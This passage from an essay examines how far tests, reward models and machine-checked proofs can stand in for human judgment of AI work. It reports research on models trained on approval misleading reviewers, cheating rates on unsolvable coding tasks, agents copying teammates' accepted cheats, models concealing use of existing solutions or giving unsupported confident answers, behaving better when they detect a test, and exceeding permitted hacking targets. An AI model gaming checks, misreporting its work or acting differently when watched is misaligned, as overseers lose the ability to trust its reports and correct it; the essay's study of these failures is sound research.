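Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. After the models were trained with the task-specific reward model, reviewers did worse than chance. They spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote slightly more tests than before, so they had not become careless. The trained models made up more convincing evidence and wrote tangled code that passed the reviewers' own tests. When Wen and colleagues instead trained models on true correctness, the models improved at the tasks and their wrong outputs misled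 reviewers far less often.

A later paper by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on how much of this was due to ordinary RLHF. They inspected the code and found that the reward models in the reading task were never given the passage. The language model was given only the beginning, which in roughly 86–88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward models could not tell whether its answers were correct.

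Chandna and colleagues reran the general reward-model version with a newer language model, gave both models the full passage, and used a prompt that asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had slipped from about 52% to about 50%. When they removed the passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original pattern therefore depended on details of the setup as well as on the missing text. They repeated only one of the three cases and ran no human study, and they do not dispute that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. They also found that the programming setup had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but did not test how much this affected the results.

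The 2024 results are still evidence that people can be easy to mislead, because real reviewers accepted those wrong answers. They are weak evidence that a competently built training process will produce such answers. Wen and colleagues argued that the missing passages were realistic because people with little time can't check long documents either. That argument is weak for reading comprehension, where a developer can simply supply the passage, but stronger for the release memo, where no change to the code can reveal how the plan the company rejected would have turned out. The corrected experiment gives little reason to expect that training on the manager's approval would improve the advice.

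### When a fallible judge is good enough

A judge can make many mistakes and still be useful if the facts needed for a sound verdict are available and the mistakes don't favour one kind of bad output. The more outputs there are to select from, the more likely it is that one will exploit a blind spot in the judge. This makes the risk much greater in a training run that makes millions of attempts against a model of a manager's taste than when the manager picks the best of ten memos. Stopping training early, collecting fresh judgments on the new outputs and discounting the highest ratings all make a weak judge more useful.

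Repeated work is also easier to check. In the discussion of Wentworth's argument, the commenter who defended delegation said that an auditor only needs to catch enough fraud to make cheating risky. If a manager has a 20% chance of catching each bad memo, and the catches are independent, the chance of catching at least one of ten bad memos is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. That is enough to expose an unreliable author within weeks, provided the manager doesn't miss them all because of the same blind spot and the company can recover from those that get through. If the mistake is in a single irreversible decision, the same manager has only a 20% chance of catching it.

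## What passing tests shows about software

A program that applies the same tests to every patch seems much more reliable than a manager who catches one bad memo in five. Premise 2 of the optimistic argument is the stronger claim that models cannot fool such a program the way they can fool people. Software is a natural place to examine this claim because developers rely heavily on automatic checks.

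### What a test suite leaves out

A test suite runs code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. It is a proxy, since correct behaviour on a sample of cases stands in for correct behaviour on all of them. Suppose the company asks a model for a function that refunds customers, and the model writes this:

```python
def refund(order, amount):
    if amount > order.paid:
        raise ValueError("refund exceeds payment")
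    send_money(order.customer, amount)
```

A test suite for refund code checks that a £30 refund on a £100 order sends £30, and that a £120 refund on a £100 order produces an error. The code passes both tests, but it keeps no record of earlier refunds, so a customer who paid £100 can claim £100 back repeatedly.

Testing more amounts would not reveal the fault. If payments and refunds are whole numbers of pence up to £1,000, there are 10 billion combinations of the two, and the function handles the first refund correctly in all of them. It fails only when a second refund follows, so a tester has to think of trying one.

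Other faults are easy to trigger but affect few inputs. If a fault affects a share f of inputs and an engineer picks n test inputs at random, the chance that every test misses it is (1 − f)ⁿ. For a fault that affects one order in 10,000, 100 random tests miss it 99% of the time. Engineers improve on random testing by testing extreme values and inputs that caused past failures, but they can only target faults they have imagined. Training a model against a fixed test suite makes the problem worse, because it discourages only the faults that the tests detect and encourages any shortcut that makes the tests easier to pass.

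Tests also show nothing about qualities that nobody wrote a test for. The refund function could be unreadable, or write card numbers to a public log, and still pass. The company may not have wanted automatic refunds. A formal proof can cover every input, but only for the properties someone stated.

### Changes that pass the tests and fail review

SWE-bench, a widely used family of coding benchmarks, takes its tasks from real problem reports in open-source projects. As Epoch AI describes it, the model receives the problem report and the code from before the repair, and writes a patch. A program then checks that the tests that failed on the old code now pass and that the tests that passed before still pass.

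METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked whether the people who run such projects would accept these patches. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches written by five AI models released between 2024 and late 2025. Most of these patches had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had originally accepted, and they did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They approved only 68% of the human-written patches, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%. A model with 34% approval gets an adjusted score of 50%.

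Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower under the maintainers' standard than under the automatic one. Some rejections were for style, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions. Other patches broke unrelated code or did not solve the reported problem, failures that tests are supposed to detect.

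These figures are mainly evidence about the tests, since experienced maintainers would have sent back a great deal of the work that passed. They don't show how good today's models are, because the newest model compared was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and each model had one attempt, with no chance to respond to comments as a human contributor normally would. METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the problems.

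The maintainers are an imperfect standard too, since they rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had once accepted. But their opinion is the only available measure of readability and fit with the rest of the code, so a company that cares about those qualities still has to rely on human approval for part of its bug fix.

### How often models cheat

Models can also cheat by passing tests without doing the task. For example, they can write code that gives the right answers only for the test cases, tamper with the tests or copy an available solution. Anthropic measures this with coding tasks that can't be solved honestly, so any attempt to pass is an attempt to cheat. The technology site AllThings.How and *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, give the rates with and without a prompt that tells the model not to cheat.

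| Model | Cheating rate by default | Cheating rate when told not to |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |

The instruction made much more difference to Opus 4.7 than to its predecessor. Cheating is probably rarer on everyday work, where a model can usually succeed without it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports how often cheating occurred during training. Claude Opus 4.8 read samples of training episodes and looked for attempts to get answers or hidden tests from outside the task's own materials. In a large group of coding environments, cheating earned a reward in about 0.06% of episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. Attempts were far more common. In the environments that the newest models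 shared, Opus 4.8 flagged 20% to 28% of episodes for every model, although some of that behaviour may have been harmless. The 0.06% rate is low, but over a million episodes it would mean about 600 rewarded cheats, plus any that Opus 4.8 missed.

Checks were much weaker in the environments where models learned to operate graphical interfaces. Anthropic audited these and found that around half either rewarded cheating or made it possible. Some showed a login screen but gave no password, and training had rewarded the model for guessing one. In new environments with the same obstacle, on every attempt, every Claude model that Anthropic tried looked for a way to log in. Anthropic had searched for flaws before training, but partly with older models that were not capable enough to find them, so a check that works against one generation of models may fail against the next.

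Cheating also makes it harder to measure how capable a model is. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long a skilled person would need. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated. The model's time horizon was about 11.3 hours with the cheats counted as failures and more than 270 hours with them counted as successes. METR regarded neither number as robust. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found a smaller distortion when it ran a benchmark under stricter conditions and Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate fell from 91.2% to 82.0%. Cursor reports that such gaps were larger for newer models, though less so for OpenAI's, and that its own model had the largest gap on one benchmark.

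Real progress and cheating can occur in the same piece of work. In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Fable 5 to speed up the training of an image-recognition network, which had to reach 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. The record was 1.98 seconds. The scoring program measured a 22.0% improvement. After the researchers audited Fable 5's best run and discounted the cheating, the improvement was 7.6%, still enough for a new record. Fable 5 had introduced a technique new to this contest, starting the training on shrunken pictures. It had also moved some of the work outside the timed period and resubmitted its code many times in the hope of getting a faster machine. In its notes, it called only the real speed-ups "genuine", but it did not describe the others as cheating.

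### How a faulty test affects a team of agents

A faulty test can lead AI agents to cheat even when no model is being trained on it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The rules forbade cheating, so an honest agent had to submit code that failed the test or report the fault. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. The rate was 94% among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, and 4% among those that had seen only honest work.

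The agents were partly copying a method that worked, but acceptance also mattered. In one experiment, agents saw nobody else's code. Only 4 of 68 cheated when they worked in teams and their instructions did not mention acceptance, compared with 30 of 68 when they worked alone and their instructions said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Vaid attributes this to agents treating acceptance as permission. Withdrawing that permission had a limited effect. An AI reviewer that read the code approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw those cheats, nearly all marked as rejected, also cheated.

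This weakens the argument for occasional auditing, which relied on each audit having an independent chance of catching a cheat. If a whole team starts using the same trick after one cheat is accepted, a reviewer who misses it once will probably miss it every time.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and gave every agent a problem with a faulty test, so the rates are weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary work. Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning reduced this to 12, and a second reduced it to 2.

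### Repairing a test

A good defense of automatic checks is that people can repair them. Once somebody notices the double refund, an engineer can add a test that requests the same refund twice and run it on every version of the function the model has written. Nobody can do the same with a release manager's weakness for confident prose. The manager may not know about it, and correcting its effects would mean rereading all the old memos.

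The CIFAR-10 experiment shows how well this can work. The researchers changed the scoring program to count the time for preparation that Fable 5 had moved outside the timed period, and ran the solution 200 times on the same type of machine. They could then tell how much of the improvement was real.

Finding the fault takes the most effort. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the company's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with 731 public tasks on which the best scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated them, with a researcher making the final decision, and five software engineers separately reviewed each one. The AI-assisted review classed 27.4% of the whole benchmark as broken, and the engineers' review classed 34.1% as broken. Many of the faults could make correct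 work fail, because the tests required details that the instructions had left out. Others let incomplete work pass. The engineers named thin test coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, more than twice the share in the AI-assisted review.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation that other developers use this benchmark. It also reports that such faults have become easier to find, because AI models can now examine tests and failed attempts in a depth that used to cost too much. The auditors still had to use judgment to decide what each task was meant to require. But they were judging a fixed set of tests that anyone could inspect and dispute, and each correction applies to all future work.

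Rerunning a corrected test fixes the scores, but it doesn't undo what a model learned from the old ones. Anthropic removed the faulty interface environments from future training runs, but the current model had already trained in them. Developers can't count on finding such faults before training, though how much harm a small share of wrong rewards does is a separate question.

### Lower rates in newer models

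Some recent models cheat much less. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the model fails to mention flawed code far less often than any of its predecessors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test in which models faced a difficult or impossible hacking task. In 48% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target it had permission to attack, while GPT-6 Astra never did. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that on a benchmark of tasks with tempting shortcuts, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5, about 30%.

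A low cheating rate may partly reflect a model's ability to recognise a test. When peralice added a line to one task saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. These are quick, tentative measurements of a single task, but Anthropic's own analysis points in a similar direction. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic found signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for other recent models. Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse.

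### Where the exploitation goes

Automatic checks stop a model from raising its score by appealing to a rater's tastes, which is a large advantage over millions of training attempts. But the model can still raise its score without improving its work by exploiting differences between the tests and what the company wants, or any weakness in the system that runs the tests. Premise 2 is therefore right about flattery, but wrong if it means that developers can assume a high score reflects good work.

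A model can also mislead people about code that passes its tests, because the tests score the code and not the model's account of it. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 coding tasks whose solutions were already in the files, and the model used such a solution without telling the user 70.1% of the time. The resulting code might be good, but a manager would get a false idea of what the model can do unaided. When Anthropic reviewed about 1.5 million training episodes for Claude Opus 5, the clearest problem was confident answers that the model's private reasoning did not support. On a visual puzzle, the model guessed, then told the user that it had worked out how the pattern would fold. A program that compares only the final answer with a key rewards a lucky guess, whatever the model's explanation.

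Such accounts can mislead even someone who is looking for cheating. While checking Fable 5.2's results, peralice read the model's descriptions of its solutions and at first concluded that the automatic graders had wrongly flagged it for cheating. The graders were right, because the numbers in the descriptions differed from those in the code, and the difference changed what the code did.

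## What a machine-checked proof leaves to human judgment

A mathematical proof can cover every possible sequence of refunds, including the double refund that the tests missed, and a computer can check each step of the proof. No other automatic check comes as close to satisfying premise 2, so if a proof still requires some human judgment, weaker checks probably will too.

### How a proof assistant works

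A proof assistant is software for writing mathematics in a formal language so that a computer can check every step. Lean is the most popular among mathematicians, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). More than 700 people have contributed to its library, mathlib, which contains nearly 300,000 theorems that new proofs can build on. Formalising a proof used to be very slow. The proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years to formalise. In 2026, Anthropic's AI wrote a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

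Lean treats a statement as a kind of data type and a proof as an object of that type. Just as an ordinary compiler uses types to stop a programmer from putting a name where a number belongs, Lean uses them to reject any argument that doesn't establish the stated theorem. An author can find the proof by any method, including guesswork or an AI model. A small component of Lean called the kernel then checks every step. If the kernel works correctly, a proof that passes is valid no matter who wrote it or why.

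Kernels can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the false proof exploited a missing check in the kernel. It also passed an out-of-date version of an independent checker, which had an unrelated bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of the bug report. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean now comes with four additional kernels, and users can run a proof through all of them. Breitner (2026), one of Lean's developers, writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to.

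Readers can skip a machine-checked proof, but they still have to read the statement of the theorem, the definitions it uses and any extra axioms the proof assumes. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem takes about two lines.

### A sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose the software company wants a function that sorts prices from lowest to highest. An engineer asks an AI model to write one and to prove that its output is always in order. The model returns this:

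```lean
def sort (prices : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem sort_ordered (prices : List Nat) :
    (sort prices).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) :=
  List.Pairwise.nil
```

The function ignores its input and returns an empty list. The theorem is that no price in the output is greater than a price that comes after it. An empty list has no prices to be out of order, so the theorem is true and the kernel accepts the proof.

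The engineer forgot to require that the output contain the same prices as the input. Even this condition needs care. If she requires every price in the output to appear in the input, the empty list still passes. If she also requires every price in the input to appear in the output, a function could turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 and lose a price. Each price has to appear the same number of times in both lists, which she can state as a second theorem:

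```lean
theorem sort_keeps (prices : List Nat) :
    (sort prices).Perm prices
```

Nobody can prove this theorem for the function above, because it is false for every list that contains a price.

The kernel could not have detected the gap. Another company might need only a placeholder function whose output is never out of order. The proof would be just as valid for that company, and its file would be identical to the first company's because neither file records what the company wants. The engineer could have found the problem by running the function on three prices, or by trying to prove that the output is always as long as the input. Either way, she would be relying on an idea of sorting that she had not written into the specification.

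Even the repaired specification leaves out speed. A function that tried every ordering until it found a sorted one would satisfy both theorems, but it might have to try about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings to sort 20 different prices.

### How often formal statements go wrong

Most formal mathematics starts as ordinary mathematical prose, which a person or an AI model translates into formal language. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. It says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. This is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

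Someone would notice that mistake quickly, because nobody can prove a false statement. Mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove are more dangerous. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set, such as the numbers from 0 to 1, attains its maximum. The theorem requires one point where the function is at least as large as it is everywhere else. If a translator reverses the order of the conditions, the statement requires only that for every point there is some point where the function is at least as large, which is trivially true because the two points can be the same. The paper reports some change of meaning in 19% of an AI system's translations of graduate-level analysis.

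Experts make these mistakes too. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues translated the main results of 50 recent papers from a leading journal by hand. They reviewed every translation in depth, but AI models then found mistakes in 11 of the 50. In seven other cases, the theorem was false as printed because it left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. For example, one paper's upper bound on a probability becomes zero in a case its authors had not meant to include. After corrections, nobody had found further mistranslations, and by October AI systems had proved 40 of the statements.

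Benchmarks contain similar errors. Browning and colleagues report that Formal Conjectures, a collection of 3,604 statements, has had 511 corrections for mistranslation, though some statements may have needed more than one. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found 16 unprovable statements in a widely used set of 488 competition problems. It also found statements that were much easier than the original problems, and a model that proves one of these gets full credit for the original.

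*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) tested how well AI systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. An agent built on GPT-5.2 produced 198 translations that compiled, meaning Lean accepted them as well-formed. Two judge models rejected 67 of these, and human reviewers confirmed that 54 (27% of the 198) had the wrong meaning. The agent could revise its work using Lean's error messages, which helped it produce more translations that compiled, but nearly half of the additional ones failed the test for meaning. Revising until Lean reports no errors can introduce mistakes that Lean can't detect, much as training against a fixed test suite can introduce mistakes that the tests miss.

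Newer models did far better, and mistranslation is becoming rare for textbook mathematics. One of the judges rejected 54 translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but a further review by AI models classed only four of those as real translation errors. The judge may also have accepted a few wrong translations, since an expert who checked 70 of the earlier agent's accepted translations found three that were wrong.

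Research mathematics is harder to check because the definitions can be very long. An AI system built by Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. According to the Xena blog, about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the Lean statement means, and the blogger has not met anyone who claims to have checked them all carefully. The strongest evidence that the Lean statement matches the theorem is that Axiom's system proved it. If a definition misdescribed a group on the list, the real group would usually be missing and the statement would be false. The proof therefore rules out many errors in the definitions, but not a definition so loose that it lets extra groups onto the list.

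### Verified software and its assumptions

A proof about how software will behave has to make assumptions about the physical machine that runs it. One of the best-known examples is the proof for seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer, unrelated to Lean's kernel). Researchers completed a proof in 2009 that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code behave as the specification describes. The project publishes a list of the assumptions behind its proofs. The processor must work as documented, some code written in the processor's own language must be correct, and the start-up code must leave the machine in the right state. Devices that can write directly to memory must not overwrite the kernel. The proofs also don't cover leaks of secret information through the time operations take.

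These assumptions are reasonable for many uses, but someone has to decide whether they hold for a particular aircraft or medical device. Even when the proof is correct, an attacker may be able to recover a password by measuring response times.

AI models now write verified programs too. In 2025 they were much better at writing specifications than proofs. Ye and colleagues tested both in *Verina*, a benchmark of 189 Lean programming tasks. The best model wrote a correct and complete specification for about half of the tasks but a valid proof for only about one in 20. Proofs have since become much easier to obtain. In 2026, Claude models wrote con-leche, one of Lean's new kernels, and proved it consistent under Breitner's close supervision. Mathematicians then used it to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

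Con-leche's specification is also incomplete. As de Moura describes it, the proof shows that set theory provides a model for everything con-leche accepts, which rules out accepting a contradiction. A checker that rejected every proof would also satisfy this specification, just as the empty list satisfied the first specification for sorting. The evidence that con-leche is useful comes from running it on all of mathlib, which it checks in about 100 seconds. The consistency proof also assumes that the underlying set theory is consistent, and it doesn't cover bugs in the compiler. Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, because the same bug is very unlikely to occur in both compilers.

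A proof checker is unusually easy to specify because logicians have studied for a century what it should do. The payment system has to follow tax law, card-network rules and the company's own refund policy. If the specification requires only that no single refund exceed the original payment, the function that allowed double refunds satisfies it. The correct condition is that the total refunded on an order never exceeds the payment. A reader commenting on *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) argues that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard work moves to writing specifications like this. But easier proofs also make specifications easier to improve, because an engineer can try a condition, see what kind of program satisfies it and write a stricter condition the same day.

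### Two proofs from 2026

OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers on 6 October 2026, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena reports that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. A paper can therefore be called "verified" when Lean has checked only a much smaller result than its main theorem.

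A written proof and a Lean proof of the same theorem may differ. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that this happened with OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. They also prove that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that the problem is harder than deciding whether a program halts. This limit applies to programs handling all possible texts, so a specialist may still be able to settle what one particular theorem means. Readers can rely on the Lean proof to know whether the theorem is true, but they can't assume that Lean has checked the written argument if they want to learn from it.

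On 24 November, OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which Kalai (2026) describes in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*. A polytope is the counterpart of a polygon in any number of dimensions. Its diameter is the number of edges on the shortest path between the two corners that are farthest apart. The conjecture was that the diameter never exceeds some fixed polynomial in the number of dimensions and the number of flat sides. A disproof must show that for every polynomial there is a polytope with a larger diameter. If the formal statement had reversed the order, so that for every polytope there was a polynomial smaller than its diameter, it would have been trivial to prove, because zero is a polynomial.

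The definitions are standard, so a specialist can check the statement with much less work than checking the proof would take. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, the optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts explains that she accepted the result because it had a Lean certificate, though she hadn't looked at the proof. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman also believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). Experts are planning an online seminar to study the new results.

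Huiberts also explains why the disproof has little practical importance. Researchers cared about the conjecture partly because of the simplex method, a standard way of solving optimisation problems. In theory, the method walks along the edges of a polytope from corner to corner, so a large diameter could make it very slow. Real implementations use many tricks that this picture leaves out, and Huiberts calls the picture a gross oversimplification. She and her colleagues had already shown that a version that slightly shifts the problem's limits runs in polynomial time. The smallest polytope in OpenAI's construction has about 10 to the power 10¹⁹ dimensions. Lean can confirm that the diameter grows as stated, but judging whether the diameter matters requires knowing how engineers use the simplex method.

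OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, needed a different kind of reading. The models found the proof on 18 October, and a Lean version followed a day later. The conjecture belongs to mathematical analysis, where Browning and colleagues found that authors often leave conventions unstated. Even the familiar Fourier transform can have several definitions, and the correct one may depend on the context. The conjecture is also a family of inequalities covering a range of cases, and Lean code that stated only some of them would still compile.

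OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". The company asked outside experts to organise groups of researchers to understand the new results, and it published the written and formal proofs together on 26 October. For an earlier set of ten results, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that staff helped to formalise the proofs and took responsibility for their correctness. In both cases, people were still working on what the results meant after a computer had checked the logic.

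### Proving that an AI system is safe

Some researchers hope to use proofs to control AI systems themselves. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a general approach with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may establish an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

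Suppose an AI system controls a chemical plant. The world model contains equations for temperature and pressure, and the specification requires the pressure to stay below 10 bar. The verifier proves that, if the equations are right, the chance of exceeding 10 bar in a year is at most one in a million. The engineers, however, think there is a 1% chance that the equations leave out something important, such as corrosion in a valve. The probability of exceeding the limit in the real plant is then at most

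0.000001 + 0.01 = 0.010001

or about 1%. Almost all of this figure comes from the engineers' opinion of the model. A better proof could remove only the first term.

Critics argue that for the most serious risks, the second term would be large or impossible to estimate. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson points out that a proof about symbols gives a guarantee about the physical world only as far as the symbols describe it correctly. Nobody has a model of the human body that would let a verifier work out whether an arbitrary new molecule is poisonous, or a formal definition of harm that people would accept. A specification that counted only deaths as harm would allow an AI to injure people, and one that prohibited every injury would prevent surgery.

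Supporters of the approach can reply that a specification doesn't need to define all harm. A limit on pressure, or a rule that a program may not send data outside its own network, is narrow enough to write down. The world model can cautiously allow for any rate of corrosion within a wide range. Sensors can check the plant against the model's predictions, and if the two diverge, a simple back-up controller can shut the plant down. The assumptions are also written down before anything goes wrong, so outside engineers can inspect and challenge them much more easily than a manager's reasons for trusting a memo.

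This reply is convincing for systems that act through a few well-understood channels, but much weaker for advice. The release memo affects the company only through what the manager decides after reading it, so the world model would have to predict the manager, the customers and the sales weekend. For a treaty, it would also have to predict other governments. The specification would also have to define which outcomes are acceptable, and Rittel and Webber thought a pluralistic society could not settle that question objectively.

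### Which theorems are worth proving

A correct statement with a correct proof may still not be worth having. In *Math 2.0* (Tao, 2026), a public lecture, the mathematician Terence Tao observes that mathematicians broadly agree about what counts as a correct proof but may disagree about which mathematics is interesting. For most of the field's history, proofs were scarce, and solving a hard problem usually required ideas that taught other mathematicians something, so solving problems was a good proxy for the field's longer-term goals. Tao argues that AI has made proofs abundant and that solving problems is no longer a good proxy for those goals, so pursuing solutions alone now does harm.

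In *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it* (Calegari, 2026), the number theorist Frank Calegari discusses the Langlands program, a vast set of conjectures that connect different areas of mathematics. He thinks that even if AI had solved every problem in the program, it would be naive to say AI had "solved number theory", just as it would be naive to say the periodic table solved chemistry.

Many people outside mathematics care more about results than about understanding. Tao asked his audience how comfortable they would be with an AI-produced cancer treatment that had a formal certificate of correctness and a successful phase 3 trial, if no human understood how the AI had found it. Critics answered that a patient with advanced cancer would obviously take it. The computer scientist Jessica Hullman argues in *Verification Is Not Knowledge* (2026) that this misses what worries people about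 the example. The AI might have passed the trial by exploiting a weakness in it, and if the treatment later failed, nobody could explain what the original claim had rested on or respond when it was challenged. She traces the critics' view to the ideal of a "value-free" science, in which ethical and social values have no place in judging evidence.

The critics are right about the patient, since a good trial measures whether people live longer, and doctors already use drugs whose mechanisms they don't fully understand. Hullman's argument matters more for decisions that go beyond the trial, such as whether to give the drug to children or combine it with another. A theorem states exactly which cases it covers, so mathematics can separate correctness from understanding more cleanly than medicine can. The success of automatic checks in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that they can work in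 other fields.

In *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026), Grant Sanderson, who makes popular mathematics videos, proposes that original and compelling "motivated explanations" should earn the kind of academic credit that new proofs have traditionally earned. This would fit the field's goals better, but no program can decide whether an explanation is compelling. Mathematicians would have to read and judge it, which would leave room for rater exploitation.

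## Why AI improves faster where answers can be checked

Mathematicians can use a proof checker to decide which arguments to accept, and developers can use its accurate scores to train AI. Wei thinks this second use explains where AI improves fastest. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easy the result is to verify, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify.

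"Proportional" is imprecise here, because ease of verification has no unit. The claim about solvable tasks is also hard to refute, because a defender can say that any unsolved problem isn't solvable yet. But Wei also made a bolder prediction, that within a few years AI would solve any solvable problem with all five of his properties. If the law is right, AI's skill at work like the release memo will lag behind its skill at work like the bug fix, and premise 3 will depend mostly on how much important work people can make checkable.

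### How cheap scores speed up learning

DeepSeek trained R1 on 512 answers at every step. If a developer trained a model on release memos in the same way, and managers spent ten minutes scoring each memo, a single step would take about 85 hours of reading and 1,000 steps would take about 43 working years. Computers can test 512 software patches in parallel in minutes. A reward model could score the memos just as quickly, but the language model would eventually learn to exploit it, as DeepSeek found.

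Delay is a worse problem than reading time because each step starts from the model the previous step produced. If the developer waited a week to see how each release turned out, 1,000 steps would take 19 years, and hiring more managers would not shorten that. Wei gives the same reason why progress is so much faster in the digital world than in the physical world.

Random mistakes by the managers matter less than a bias they share, which extra scores can't correct. Say half the memos are good and managers misjudge 30% of all memos at random. Good memos then pass 70% of the time and bad ones 30%, so the measured difference between them shrinks to 40% of its true size. The developer needs about six times as many scores (1/0.4² = 6.25) to measure it equally well, which is expensive but possible.

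Checks also help after training. Wei's example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes many solutions to a problem, scores them and builds on the best. It can search, for instance, for the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of unit size. Only the best answer counts, so the system doesn't have to be reliable. If each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of success, 1,000 independent attempts will include at least one success 63% of the time, and the system can find it by checking each attempt. A model that wrote one good release memo in 1,000 would be useless to the company, because the manager couldn't tell which one it was. The most impressive results in checkable fields can therefore be far better than the model's typical attempt, so comparing those results with its work in other fields exaggerates the difference in its skill.

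### Open problems in mathematics

The rate at which open mathematical problems are being resolved fits the law well. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any single year was four.

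Counterexamples, which are often easy to check, made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

A reliable check makes training and searching easier, but a problem can still be too hard for the model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines OpenAI's release of 6 October, in which the company reported full or partial results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had posed to its model, or about 9%. All 4,000 came from mathematics, the field with the most reliable checks, but the model has so far made no reported progress on the rest.

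Only 42% of the results OpenAI released came with a complete Lean proof, which software can check automatically. For the rest, readers still had to follow the written argument. Within days of the release, three proofs had been withdrawn and 14 had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

The number of problems solved is also a poor measure of their value. *Q* (2026), an analysis of how much AI has sped up discovery, calls solving problems from existing lists a crude metric. It finds a similar difficulty with software flaws, where reports have risen sharply overall but generally less in the more severe categories.

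### Freelance work that people grade

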